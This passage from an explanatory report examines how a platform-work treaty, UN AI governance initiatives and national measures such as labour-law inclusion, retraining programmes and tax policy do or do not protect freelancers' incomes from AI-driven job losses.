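The treaty doesn't help freelancers who deal directly with a past client, because they have no platform to hold responsible. That could leave out many of the more established freelancers, including those in India who told Natarajan and colleagues that they found work by word of mouth. Governments can also exclude limited groups of platforms or workers where they see special problems.

The treaty takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so it can't apply anywhere before mid-2027, and it applies only in countries that have ratified it. Governments have 12 to 18 months from its adoption to decide whether to ratify, according to WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*. The negotiators ran out of time to finish a companion document with more detailed guidance.

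### The UN and the summits

The UN's recent work on AI gives poorer countries more of a voice but doesn't protect freelancers' incomes. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Guterres presented a new scientific panel of 40 experts from different regions, according to UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*. The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member countries. A government could use the panel to get better evidence on lost freelance work and the dialogue to raise the issue, but neither body can tax AI companies or pay freelancers who lose work.

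On 23 November 2026 in Bridgetown, Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He repeated the call at the Security Council the next day. The framework would set common baselines for frontier AI, methods for testing it and safeguards against its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres also wants the companies that build AI to be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are.

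These proposals mainly address dangerous systems. A drug company is liable if its medicine injures a patient, but it owes nothing to a rival that loses sales. Similarly, an AI company could meet strict safety standards and still put thousands of copywriters out of work. Covering freelancers would require a separate agreement about income, such as a fund that pays into social insurance in countries that lose service exports. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor would have to continue any negotiations.

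### What national governments can do

National governments can influence how much tax freelancers pay, whether they have health insurance and how easily they can retrain, but they can't bring foreign clients back. Natarajan and colleagues recommend including online workers in labour laws and social protection schemes, and counting them separately in labour force surveys. In practice, counting comes first, because a government can't easily plan insurance for freelancers without knowing how many there are.

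For retraining, they point to two programmes. Indonesia's Kartu Prakerja offers courses to people with and without jobs, including training in AI and data science. SPARK in the Philippines aims to narrow the gap in digital skills between men and women. They describe what both programmes offer but don't report whether participants went on to earn more. A convincing study of this would compare people who got a place with similar people who applied and didn't, then follow both groups' income for at least a year. Attendance figures or satisfaction surveys wouldn't show whether the training raised incomes.

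Retraining in general warrants caution. The freelancers who moved towards programming after ChatGPT's release were mostly already successful, and demand for programming has fallen since. A course that teaches a beginner to build websites in 2026 may prepare her for work that AI will soon do. Insurance and a simple tax system would help her whichever skills stay in demand.

When Serbia's government introduced a new tax regime, freelancers there formed the Association of Internet Workers and protested. Natarajan and colleagues report that the freelancers won new negotiations with the president. They had leverage because the tax was their own government's decision. They have no comparable way to put pressure on an AI company in California or on the clients who use its products.
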